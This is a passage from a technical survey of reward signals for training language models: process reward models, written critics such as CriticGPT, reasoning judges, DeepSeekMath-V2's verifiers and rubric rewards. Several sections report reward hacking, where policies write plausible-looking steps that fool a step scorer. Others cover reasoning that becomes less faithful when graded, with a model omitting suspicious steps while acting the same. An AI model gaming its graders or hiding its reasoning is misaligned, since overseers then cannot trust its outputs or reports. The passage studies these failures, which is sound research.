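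These labels measure eventual success, and Xie and colleagues show that treating them as labels of correctness can produce misleading scores. The false claim that 481 is prime gets a good label if the sampling model often notices the error later. A PRM that Xie and colleagues trained on such labels gave the claim 88.9 out of 100. It gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of the base-3 number 212 into 23. A correct step can get a low score like this when the sampling model makes mistakes in later steps.

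A larger sampling model does not solve the problem. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven models with the human labels in PRM800K and found that each model's labels matched the human ones on between 61% and 66.5% of steps. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1% agreement, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%.

Their remedy, published in January 2026, has two stages. In the first, a language model checks whether each successful continuation explicitly corrected the step being scored. If so, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. This raised agreement with the human labels to between 67% and 71%, depending on the models. In the second stage, the team trained a PRM on the filtered labels, replaced any label that differed from the PRM's score by more than a threshold, and retrained. They repeated this three times, lowering the threshold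 each time. This stage assumes that a large disagreement usually means a bad label, but that may not hold if the PRM has learned a systematic mistake from the data.

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter PRM. ProcessBench contains solutions to mathematics problems, with the first wrong step marked. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores zero. The last column gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests when the PRM chose among eight solutions.

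| Method | ProcessBench F1 | Accuracy when choosing among 8 |
|---|---|---|
| PRM on labels from sampled continuations | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| PRM on filtered labels | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| PRM on filtered and revised labels | 57.4 | 75.9% |
| Majority vote, no PRM | – | 75.8% |

The PRM became much better at finding errors, but its improvement at selecting solutions only brought it level with majority voting. Selecting with the PRM trained on the original labels gave a lower score than the 72.7% the policy achieved by writing its most likely solution. With a smaller policy, voting was slightly better than the improved PRM (66.3% against 65.4%). Voting needs final answers that a program can match, however, so it can't be used to choose among eight differently worded memos. Xie and colleagues did not test their PRM in reinforcement learning.

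Sampling is also expensive. Their dataset has about a million steps, so eight continuations each means around eight million partial solutions. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid most of this by looking at how a step changes the model's own probabilities:

step label = rise in log(probability of the right answer) − average rise in log(probability of a wrong answer)

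If a step doubles the probability of the right answer and halves the probability of the wrong ones, its label is 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39, which is then rescaled to between 0 and 1. Computing labels this way took 84% less time than sampling eight continuations per step, and the resulting PRM scored 58.8 instead of 38.8 on PRMBench, a test of error detection. Labels for the first steps were noisy because the model is still very uncertain then. The method still requires a known answer.

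### Labels from a model's own judgement

Developers can also ask a strong language model which step is wrong. This works without a known answer, but the model has to be able to follow the reasoning. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o located the first mistake in 70% of flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 45% of those to olympiad-level problems. Newer models should do better, though probably with a similar drop on harder problems. Developers can also combine methods. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the Qwen team filtered automatic labels by checking them against a strong model's judgement. The PRM was trained on about twelve times as many solutions as Xie and colleagues used, and it scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o.

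Implicit rewards need outcome labels but no step labels. The best-known version is PRIME, from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025). It defines the score of a whole answer by comparing two language models, one in training and one fixed:

score of an answer = β × log(probability under the trained model ÷ probability under the fixed model)

β is a constant. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each word fragment, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per fragment. Training adjusts only the total, so that right answers score higher than wrong ones. The terms belonging to a step then add up to a score for that step. A right answer with a total of 1.6 might consist of steps worth 0.9, −0.4 and 1.1, which suggests that the second step did not help. Nothing forces these parts to match a person's view of which step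 was wrong. But developers can keep updating the judge during training as long as they can check final answers.

Gadetsky and colleagues, in May 2026, went further and trained a PRM with neither step labels nor known answers. They take a solution and consider each possible position for the first error. For each position, they insert a mark for "correct" after every earlier step and a mark for "incorrect" after the step in question, and see how probable a language model finds those marks. Suppose a solution has two steps. The model gives a probability of 0.9 to "correct" after the first step and 0.3 to "correct" after the second. An error in step one then has a score of 0.1, an error in step two 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and no error 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the second step looks like the first mistake. (The actual method adds logarithms, which gives the same order.)

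The team puts many solutions into one prompt, so that the model can use the earlier ones as examples, and trains a PRM to favour error positions that score highly across the whole batch. They had to correct for the model's tendency to assign high probability to labels that put the error in the same place in every solution, whether or not those labels were correct. On grade-school problems in ProcessBench, the resulting PRM reached an F1 of 58.3, compared with 49.8 for the same language model judging each solution by itself. On the hardest problems, it reached 39.8, compared with 26.6.

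Gadetsky and colleagues found that the source of a PRM's training labels made almost no difference when it chose among eight solutions from a mathematics model. They tested ten PRMs, including versions trained with human labels, sampled continuations, implicit rewards and no labels. All ten had an average accuracy between 60.0% and 60.8%, while perfect choices would have reached 69.1%.

This method needs no labels, which makes it attractive for legal or business reasoning, but so far the evidence comes only from mathematics. The PRM is also limited to judgements that the language model could already make. If the model wrongly treats a precedent as overruled, more unlabelled memos won't correct the error.

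### Combining the scores and using them

To compare whole answers, developers have to turn several step scores into one. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones were. Others take the lowest score, the average or the score of the last step. The choice can change which answer wins, as these invented solutions illustrate:

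| Solution | Product | Minimum | Average | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten steps, all 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B: ten steps, the fourth 0.30 and the rest 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| C: four steps, all 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The product ranks C above A only because C is shorter. The last step's score doesn't distinguish A from B, so using it is sensible only when each score covers all the reasoning up to that point, as in Gan and colleagues' method. Gadetsky and colleagues found the last step's score marginally better than the product in their tests.

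The simplest use of a combined score is best-of-n, which has its own section below. Developers can also use step scores to drop a bad solution before the policy finishes writing it. Gan and colleagues did this with beam search. They kept four partial solutions at a time, generated up to twelve possible next steps for each, and had a PRM choose the best four results. A small policy solved 79.8% of 500 MATH problems with their own PRM. It solved 61.4% with a PRM trained only on a fifth of the human labels in PRM800K, less than the 65.8% it solved with a single attempt and no PRM.

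Yet that second PRM raised accuracy to 76.0% when it was used to choose among finished solutions from the same policy. Beam search applies the PRM after every step, which creates many more chances to keep a bad partial solution that the PRM scores too highly. Uesato and colleagues had also found, in early experiments, that choosing after each step was slightly worse than choosing among complete solutions.

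In reinforcement learning, a developer can use the product or minimum of the step scores as a single reward for the whole answer. GRPO then gives every step the same advantage, which discards the information about where the mistake occurred. The developer can instead reward each step separately, but if the total is the sum of these rewards, the policy can increase it by writing extra easy steps. PURE, the training method that Gadetsky and colleagues used, therefore bases the total on approximately the lowest step score, which extra easy steps can't raise.

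### Answers without an answer key

Mathematics suits process supervision because many problems have a short final answer that a program can check. Sampled continuations, implicit rewards and the contrastive labels of Lee, Hong and Lee all rely on that answer. Mathematical steps are also short, and most are plainly right or wrong.

A legal memo has no answer key, so labelling its steps by sampling would require an expert to judge every continuation. A memo with ten steps and eight continuations per step would need 80 judgements. Attorneys' time in *JudgmentBench* cost $16 per judgement, which would bring the total to about $1,280. Having the expert mark the steps of the original memo would be much cheaper.

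Lightman and colleagues also argue that without an answer key, a person can only confirm that a solution is right by looking for its first mistake, so recording where the mistake is takes little extra work. This favours process supervision in such fields. A lawyer who reads a memo closely enough to reject it has usually already found the mistake that a step label would record. Deciding how to label a step may be harder. A premise about how a court would read a clause can be arguable without being correct or incorrect, and a memo may discuss several independent issues, so that one bad step leaves most of the reasoning intact.

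Researchers have nevertheless built PRMs for other fields. *VersaPRM* (2025) uses synthetic reasoning data to cover several domains. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that VersaPRM's data was labelled mainly automatically, with a small manual quality check. *Fin-PRM* (2025) covers financial reasoning. Zheng and colleagues also describe MedS³, a medical system that started from about 8,000 examples chosen by people and expanded them automatically, using reasoning that fixed rules could check. For program code, CodePRM runs the code and uses the results to label the steps.

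The medical and coding systems show that this work still depends heavily on easy checks. They extend process supervision to new subjects, but only to the parts where a rule or a test can settle the result. For open-ended advice, process supervision has to rely on human labels, a judge model or a method like Gadetsky and colleagues'. Later sections cover LegalReasoner, which has a step verifier for legal judgments, and evidence reviews with steps that fixed rules can check.

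### Why DeepSeek rejected process reward models

DeepSeek considered PRMs for R1 but decided against them, partly because of the reward hacking that made it avoid other learned judges for mathematics and code. It also reported that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and that it is hard to tell whether a step is correct because automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and manual labelling doesn't scale. Another reason it gave was that retraining a PRM takes extra resources and complicates the training process. DeepSeek found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding search, but thought the benefits too small to justify the additional computation in large-scale training.

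Later work has weakened some of these objections. Zheng and colleagues describe AdaptiveStep, which places step boundaries according to the model's confidence, and labels have become much cheaper. Reward hacking remains the most serious problem. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a policy to maximise the product of a PRM's step scores. On a set of hard problems, the scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. The policy had learned to write steps that looked plausible. One geometry answer, for example, had neatly numbered steps and a high score but contained a basic error and reached the wrong result.

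A second PRM helped confirm this. The policy's answers averaged 0.51 under the PRM used in training but 0.03 under Math-Shepherd's. Answers from a policy trained with the team's own method averaged 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies got fewer than 2% of these problems right, so the better steps had not yet led to better answers.

Gadetsky and colleagues saw a faster failure when they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a process reward model (PRM) trained on human step labels. The run collapsed within 50 iterations. Training against their unsupervised PRM finished without signs of reward hacking and gave slightly better results than rewarding correct final answers. But when they used a general model of the same size, it eventually exploited both PRMs. The team has not fully explained why the unsupervised PRM was more robust.

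### Visible reasoning as a record

Scoring the reasoning can also make it a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Developers read a model's visible reasoning to find out why it acted the way it did. If a grader rewards steps that look sound, training can favour those steps whether or not the answer depended on them. If the grader penalises suspicious steps, the model may learn to leave them out and still act the same way. OpenAI's "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026) describes keeping automated graders from seeing this reasoning.

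Uesato and colleagues had hoped that process supervision would have the opposite effect. They reasoned that people must understand a step to approve it, so process supervision should keep reasoning understandable and might help expose deceptive strategies. That hope is reasonable for the explanation a reader receives. A legal memo is an explanation, and a PRM can score its steps without access to what the model wrote privately beforehand. This removes direct training pressure on the private reasoning, but the reasons in the memo may still not be the ones that produced its conclusion.

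### Using step scores only when answer checks fail

VeriGate reduces reward hacking by using the PRM only when every answer in a group is wrong. Without the PRM, GRPO would learn nothing from these groups, which are common on hard problems. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got no correct answer in its group for 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in a harder set. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the answer check alone determines the update.

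When every answer in a group is wrong, the method adds each step's score to the scores of all later steps in the same answer, so a step also gets credit for the reasoning that follows it. It then turns these sums into advantages as GRPO does with whole-answer scores. A habit that raised every sum equally would gain nothing, since the average would rise too, but a trick that appears in only some answers could still be rewarded. The sums also favor early steps and longer answers regardless of quality. If every step scores 0.5, the first step of a ten-step answer gets 5 and the last gets 0.5.

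Restricting the PRM mattered more than how its scores were turned into advantages. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Ordinary GRPO, with no PRM, reached 24.8%.

| Use of step scores | On all groups | Only on all-wrong groups |
|---|---|---|
| Product as a single reward | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's separate step advantages | 21.7% | 27.8% |

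Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved on GRPO by about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Those figures are averages of relative gains, and average accuracy was only 3.0 and 1.6 points higher than with GRPO. Unrestricted use also did much less damage to the larger model, lowering its accuracy by about one point when the product was used as a single reward.

Gan and colleagues repeated the restricted set-up with several PRMs on another policy, and most of them didn't help. GRPO without a PRM reached an average of 63.0%. Adding a PRM trained on human step labels lowered the average to 59.0%, below the untrained policy's 59.2%. Adding their own PRM raised it to 65.4%, but the gain came entirely from AIME, the competition that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, where accuracy rose from 23.3% to 38.9%. On the other five tests, the average was 70.7% with their PRM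 and 70.9% without one.

VeriGate also depends on a quick, reliable answer check to determine when the PRM should take over. No program can check whether all the memos in a group of sixteen legal memos are wrong, so the PRM would have to score every group, the arrangement that did worst in mathematics.

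## Critics that write out what is wrong

A step score can show where a memo goes wrong, but it doesn't explain the mistake. A critic explains the faults it finds in writing. In an example from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), a story about a quiet, hard-working king ends by naming him as Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary set the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention that the setting is a video game. Anyone can confirm this from the story's last line and use the critique to correct the summary. With only a low score, the reader would have had to search the whole story for the problem, and the policy would have had nothing specific to change.

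Critics save an expert's time only if enough of the faults they name are real and she can confirm them quickly. Suppose a lawyer takes 60 minutes to find a serious fault in a memo by herself and five minutes to check one that a critic names. If a quarter of the named faults are real, she spends 20 minutes for each real one. If only one in twenty is real, she spends 100 minutes, which is longer than she would take without the critic. She may also be worse off if the critic misses the most serious fault and she stops looking after reading its list of smaller ones.

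### Training critics on known faults

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to critique summaries by imitating critiques written by people. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In the main experiment, people listed as many faults as they could in summaries of passages up to 3,840 tokens long. Those who saw eight critiques from a model listed about 50% more faults than those who saw none.

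A longer list could just mean that people had accepted bad critiques, so the team asked writers to produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and to record what it was. People who saw the model's critiques found the recorded flaw 45% of the time, still less than half, compared with 27% for people who didn't. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid when people had the model's help and 73% when they didn't, so the help hardly lowered the quality of the lists.

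OpenAI later used planted faults for training as well. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviews Python code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. They could test a critic model on the altered program, and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

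Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one consisting of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it named the inserted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall ratings, and PPO trained the critic against that reward model.

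Critics trained only on programs without planted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less often about critiques when they had no known bug to look for, which made the reward model less accurate.

Critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more false ones. To control this trade-off, the team sampled 28 critiques per program and kept the one with the highest total:

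total = reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose a critique of two passages scores 1.4 and a critique of four passages scores 0.8. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the first critique scores higher, 1.6 to 1.2, but raising the bonus to 0.5 puts the second ahead, 2.8 to 2.4. The team could therefore adjust how cautious the critic was by changing the bonus, without retraining it, though they didn't know which setting would be best for training a policy.

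### CriticGPT and human reviewers

The human reviewers in the comparison were contractors who worked on ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per program. On programs with inserted bugs, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. On programs with ChatGPT's own bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The 63% figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use, because CriticGPT had trained mostly on inserted bugs. Even ChatGPT's own bugs were all ones that a person had already caught, so this test left out the errors that people overlook.

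McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' results mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries. They think some people could certainly outperform the models.

CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. It did so less often than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still consider the rate quite high. Human reviewers who were given CriticGPT's comments to edit often deleted some and less often added new ones. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs. Raters preferred them to unaided human critiques 60% of the time, but CriticGPT alone did at least as well.

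The critic also helped outside programming. The team ran it on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, mostly unrelated to code. Where it named a problem, contractors reviewed the answer together with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques rated only 6% of them that poorly. Part of the difference may arise because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers, but that selection is also useful if experts can review only a few.

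McAleese and colleagues did not test whether labels from assisted reviewers produce a better policy, because that would have required expensive separate training runs. They also warn that a critic could add its own consistent biases to the labels.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Unlike CriticGPT, which leaves the verdict to a person, a generative reward model writes out its reasoning and then gives the verdict itself, so it can score answers during training. Developers can train this judge as a policy on a verifiable reward, without asking anyone to rate the reasoning. They take pairs of answers with a known preference, sample several written judgements of each pair, and reward the judgements whose verdict matches the label.

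In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge that writes down the principles it will apply to a question, then comments on the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. During training, a judgement receives a reward of 1 if it gives the labelled best answer the highest score, and −1 otherwise.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, added a stage before reinforcement learning in which the judge learned to imitate reasoning from stronger models. Those models wrote the reasoning to justify the labelled choice in about 8,700 pairs. For conversation and safety questions, RM-R1 writes a weighted list of criteria. For mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem first and compares both answers with its own solution. The largest version reached 91.8% accuracy on mathematics and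 74.1% on code on the RM-Bench benchmark, where the previous best results were 73% and 63%. On the original RewardBench, however, the best version of RM-R1 scored 91.4, below the 95.1 scored by the best reward model that outputs only a number.

Judges that work only in text are poor at exact checks. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained a judge called TIR-Judge to write and run short programs. In one test, it had to compare two letters that were supposed to be entirely in capitals and to contain at least 40 Os. An ordinary model of the same size, Qwen3-8B, counted 23 Os in the first letter and 20 in the second, then contradicted its own counts by choosing the second for having more. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 and 60 and found lower-case characters in the second, so TIR-Judge chose the first.

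Access to tools did not help much without training. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark with checkable answers, Qwen3-8B's accuracy at choosing between two answers was 65.5% without tools and 65.7% with them. When it scored answers one at a time, tools lowered its accuracy from 61.1% to 56.7%. A version of TIR-Judge trained from the same model with reinforcement learning reached 75.7% on pairs and 70.3% on single answers. A judge trained on the same data without tools was slightly better on chat and safety questions. For an insurance memo, code could check a deadline or an interest calculation, but not whether the evidence shows that the insured person choked.

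J1, another judge from 2025 trained by reinforcement learning, was more accurate when built on a larger model. Xu and colleagues list its accuracy on pairs from the same benchmark as 59.2% with 8 billion parameters and 72.8% with 70 billion.

All these rewards depend only on the verdict and, in some cases, on format and tool use. A judge that names an imaginary fault in the worse of two memos gets the same reward as one that names the real fault. A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasons it gave. Liu and colleagues noticed a related problem. When they prepared training examples by showing the judge the best answer, its critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. Unsupported reasons might also help explain why two judges with similar benchmark scores in *R-Align* had such different effects on the policies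 they trained.

### More computation for each verdict

A reward model that outputs only a number gives the same answer the same score every time. A judge that writes its reasoning can produce many different judgements of the same answers, and developers can add up the scores. If three judgements give one memo 7, 6 and 8 and another memo 6, 7 and 6, the first memo wins by 21 to 19, even though it scored lower in one of the judgements.

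Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model to predict which judgements had reached the right verdict, and counted only the half it rated highest. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of judging ability.

| Judge | 1 judgement | 8 judgements | 32 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, all judgements counted | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best-rated half counted | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

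Most of the gain came from the first eight judgements. The table slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because the single judgement was a random sample. When DeepSeek-GRM wrote its most likely judgement instead, it scored 69.9, and adding up 32 judgements gained only 1.1 points over that. Filtering raised the gain to 2.9 points. On RewardBench alone, 32 unfiltered judgements from the 27-billion-parameter judge were about as accurate as one from a 671-billion-parameter judge trained the same way.

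On problems with checkable answers, extra computation improved DeepSeek-GRM's score but did not bring it level with a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on comparable data. DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8 on PPE Correctness with one judgement and 63.2 with 32 filtered ones, while the Bradley-Terry model scored 66.7. Written judgement isn't inherently worse at such problems, since Xu and colleagues list 75.6 for the largest RM-R1, which attempts each problem itself before judging.

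The computation required grows quickly when a judge has to score a whole training run. Judging every answer in R1-Zero's run 32 times would take about 170 million written judgements, although a judge that scores several answers at once would need fewer. Developers might therefore reserve repeated judging for close decisions or for final selection.

### Checking whether the faults are real

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of judges that reach the right verdict for made-up reasons. Its system writes and checks mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which a proof-checking program can't verify.

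A model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems. Mathematical experts scored a sample of these proofs 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. A verifier then learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. If it followed the required format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores. A verifier that correctly scored a flawed proof 0 could therefore get the full reward even if every fault it listed was imaginary.

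To prevent this, experts also scored the verifier's written analyses. They checked whether the faults existed and whether they justified the score. A second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these quality scores, and the verifier's reward became:

verifier's reward = (1 − |predicted score − expert's score|) × quality of the analysis

If the quality is 0, a correct verdict now earns nothing. With this reward, the average quality of the analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, so the rise is in the proxy score that the verifier had trained on. Independent scores from experts would have been better evidence that the analyses contained fewer imaginary faults.

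The third model, the generator, writes a proof followed by an assessment of it. Before this training, a generator asked to do both tended to call its proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Its new reward covers both parts:

generator's reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × (1 − |score it gave itself − proof's score|) × quality of its assessment

The verifier supplies the proof's score and the quality score. The table shows what different responses earn if the verifier is right and the accurate assessments have a quality of 1.

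| Proof | Score the generator gave itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and rigorous | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor errors | 1 | at most 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | 1 | 0 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for hiding it, and a far higher one for repairing it. It can therefore raise its reward by looking for faults before it finishes and fixing those it can.

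As the generator improved, its remaining errors became harder for both the verifier and the experts to find. The team eventually automated the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the system makes several checks of whether the fault is real. The analysis stands if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, that score becomes the label. If no reported fault is confirmed, the label is 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

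Repeating the analysis catches more errors but makes the second check essential. If each analysis independently had a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw, at least one of 64 would find it 99.9% of the time. But if each also had a 2% chance of wrongly reporting a flaw in a sound proof, 73% of sound proofs would receive at least one false objection. Repetition also doesn't help find the kinds of error that the verifier always misses.

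### What still depends on experts

Experts supplied the first proof scores and all the quality scores used to train the meta-verifier. In the early rounds, they also labelled new proofs with help from the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced expert labels entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no agreement rate, so it is hard to tell how many errors entered the verifier's training.

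Experts also graded the most important results. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. These results took a lot of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then used the analyses to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

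The team's own verifier graded the other results, including a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 unpublished problems. DeepSeekMath-V2 came first in every category, but unlike the other two models, its generator had been trained to score well with the same line of verifiers. The expert-graded results are much stronger evidence that the proofs were correct.

### Faults that are hard to confirm

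Mathematical proofs suit this method because nearly everything needed to check them is on the page. Under Shao and colleagues' grading rules, a solution can't get full marks if it cites a published result without proving it. A legal memo, by contrast, has to cite statutes and rulings. If a critic objects that a later judgment overturned one of them, a lawyer can confirm it quickly when the critique includes the case number. If the critic objects that the memo overlooks contrary authority but doesn't name any, the lawyer has to do the research that the critic was supposed to save her. Checking a complaint that a business plan underestimates its competitors takes the same kind of research.

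McAleese and colleagues found a similar difference even in code, where contractors agreed far more often about whether a critique named a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. A developer building a critic for legal work could require it to quote the faulty passage and identify the source that contradicts that passage. This would make false objections easier to reject, but it might also lead the critic to omit real problems that no single quotation can prove.

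### Faults in long work

The evidence on long documents is weaker. In CriticGPT's training data, answers averaged fewer than 400 tokens, and McAleese and colleagues did not investigate bugs spread across many lines of a program. In a ten-page memo, the serious fault may be a conflict between an assumption on page two and a calculation on page nine, each of which looks fine by itself. Training on inserted faults may not teach a critic to find such conflicts. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so a critic trained on misquoted contract clauses might overlook a missing defence.

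The human evaluation for *FactReview* is more encouraging, since software assistance helped people find more of the known issues in a scientific paper. However, this measure leaves out errors that nobody had found before the study. A later section covers automated paper review in more detail.

### Criticism at the edge of a model's ability

Yang and colleagues point out that people may need help from models most when the work approaches or exceeds expert difficulty. At that level, the answer may be too hard for the critic as well. In RM-R1, for example, the judge solves the problem before grading the answer, so an error in its solution may lead it to mark a correct answer as wrong.

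Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. The same models could often tell that a summary was flawed without being able to describe the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink as models got larger. McAleese and colleagues found some evidence pointing the other way with CriticGPT. They trained separate classifiers to detect whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Asking a model for a specific fault may sometimes help it find one that a yes-or-no judgement misses.

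On hard competition programming problems, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. Giving them a critique of each program did not significantly improve their choices. The team suspects this was because it spent more computation on the programs than on the critiques, sampling many programs to find correct solutions but giving the critic only one attempt at each critique. It did not test whether more attempts would have helped.

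DeepSeekMath-V2 used far more computation for checking, and it seems to have been able to critique somewhat more than it could solve. On problems that it didn't fully solve, it typically found real faults in its own proofs. This evidence is limited, because there were only four such problems across the three contests. Saunders and colleagues also found that being able to criticise an answer did not guarantee a better revision. Their large models improved summaries with the help of selected critiques, but using similar computation to write revisions without critiques and keeping the best one may have worked better.

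## Rubrics that split a judgement into criteria

A critic looks for whatever faults it was trained to notice. With a rubric, someone lists the criteria before grading starts, and the judge checks the answer against each one. This replaces one hard question, such as whether a memo is good, with many narrower ones. In the Korean insurance case, one criterion might be whether the memo states that the contract covers only external accidents. Checking that takes less legal knowledge than assessing the whole memo, because whoever wrote the rubric has already decided that the point matters.

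*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls a rubric atomic if each criterion is a yes-or-no statement, and analytic if the judge scores separate qualities such as accuracy or clarity. Most of the rubrics below are atomic.

Asking a judge narrow questions can improve its verdict without further training. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a 72-billion-parameter model scored two attempts to translate a greeting into Spanish. One was correct, and the other was a jumble of several languages. When the model gave an overall score, both got 100 out of 100. When it scored whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete, the correct translation averaged 95.2 and the jumbled one averaged 0.

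### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, treat avoiding a fault as something to achieve, so a fault with a weight of −4 becomes a positive criterion with a weight of 4. The reward is then:

reward = (weights of merits achieved + sizes of weights of faults avoided) ÷ sum of the sizes of all weights

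An invented rubric for the insurance memo illustrates this:

| Criterion | Weight | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the contract's conditions for payment | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Examines whether the insured person choked | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Discusses an earlier ruling on a similar clause | 2 | Not met | 0 |
| Invents a contract term | −4 | Fault avoided | 4 |

The memo earns 12 of 14 points, for a reward of 0.86. If it had contained an invented term, it would have earned 8 of 14, or 0.57.

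Other developers divide by the positive weights alone, as *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does. The same memo then gets 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80, or 4 ÷ 10 = 0.40 with the invented term. In GRPO, the choice doesn't affect an answer's advantage within a group of answers to one question, because the two scores differ only by a shift and a rescaling. The choice does matter to a law firm that sets a pass mark. A blank page would score 0.29 under the first formula, because it contains no invented terms, and 0 under the second.

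### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. They had about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, all with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics from these answers, and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The same two models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team weighted these labels 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively.

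A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged 16 answers per prompt. The team compared two ways of using the rubric. With explicit aggregation, the judge checked each criterion separately and the formula added up the results. With implicit aggregation, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10.

There were three main baselines. In the first, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10 with no rubric. In the second, it also had the reference answer. The third used the same generic criteria for every prompt, such as whether the response was concise.

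Implicit aggregation did best overall. It improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond compared with the judge that had neither a rubric nor a reference answer. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain on a score of 30% would be 2.1 percentage points. Implicit aggregation had only a small advantage over the judge with a reference answer. Generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question.

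A second experiment helps separate the rubric's effect from the reference answer's. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
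| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

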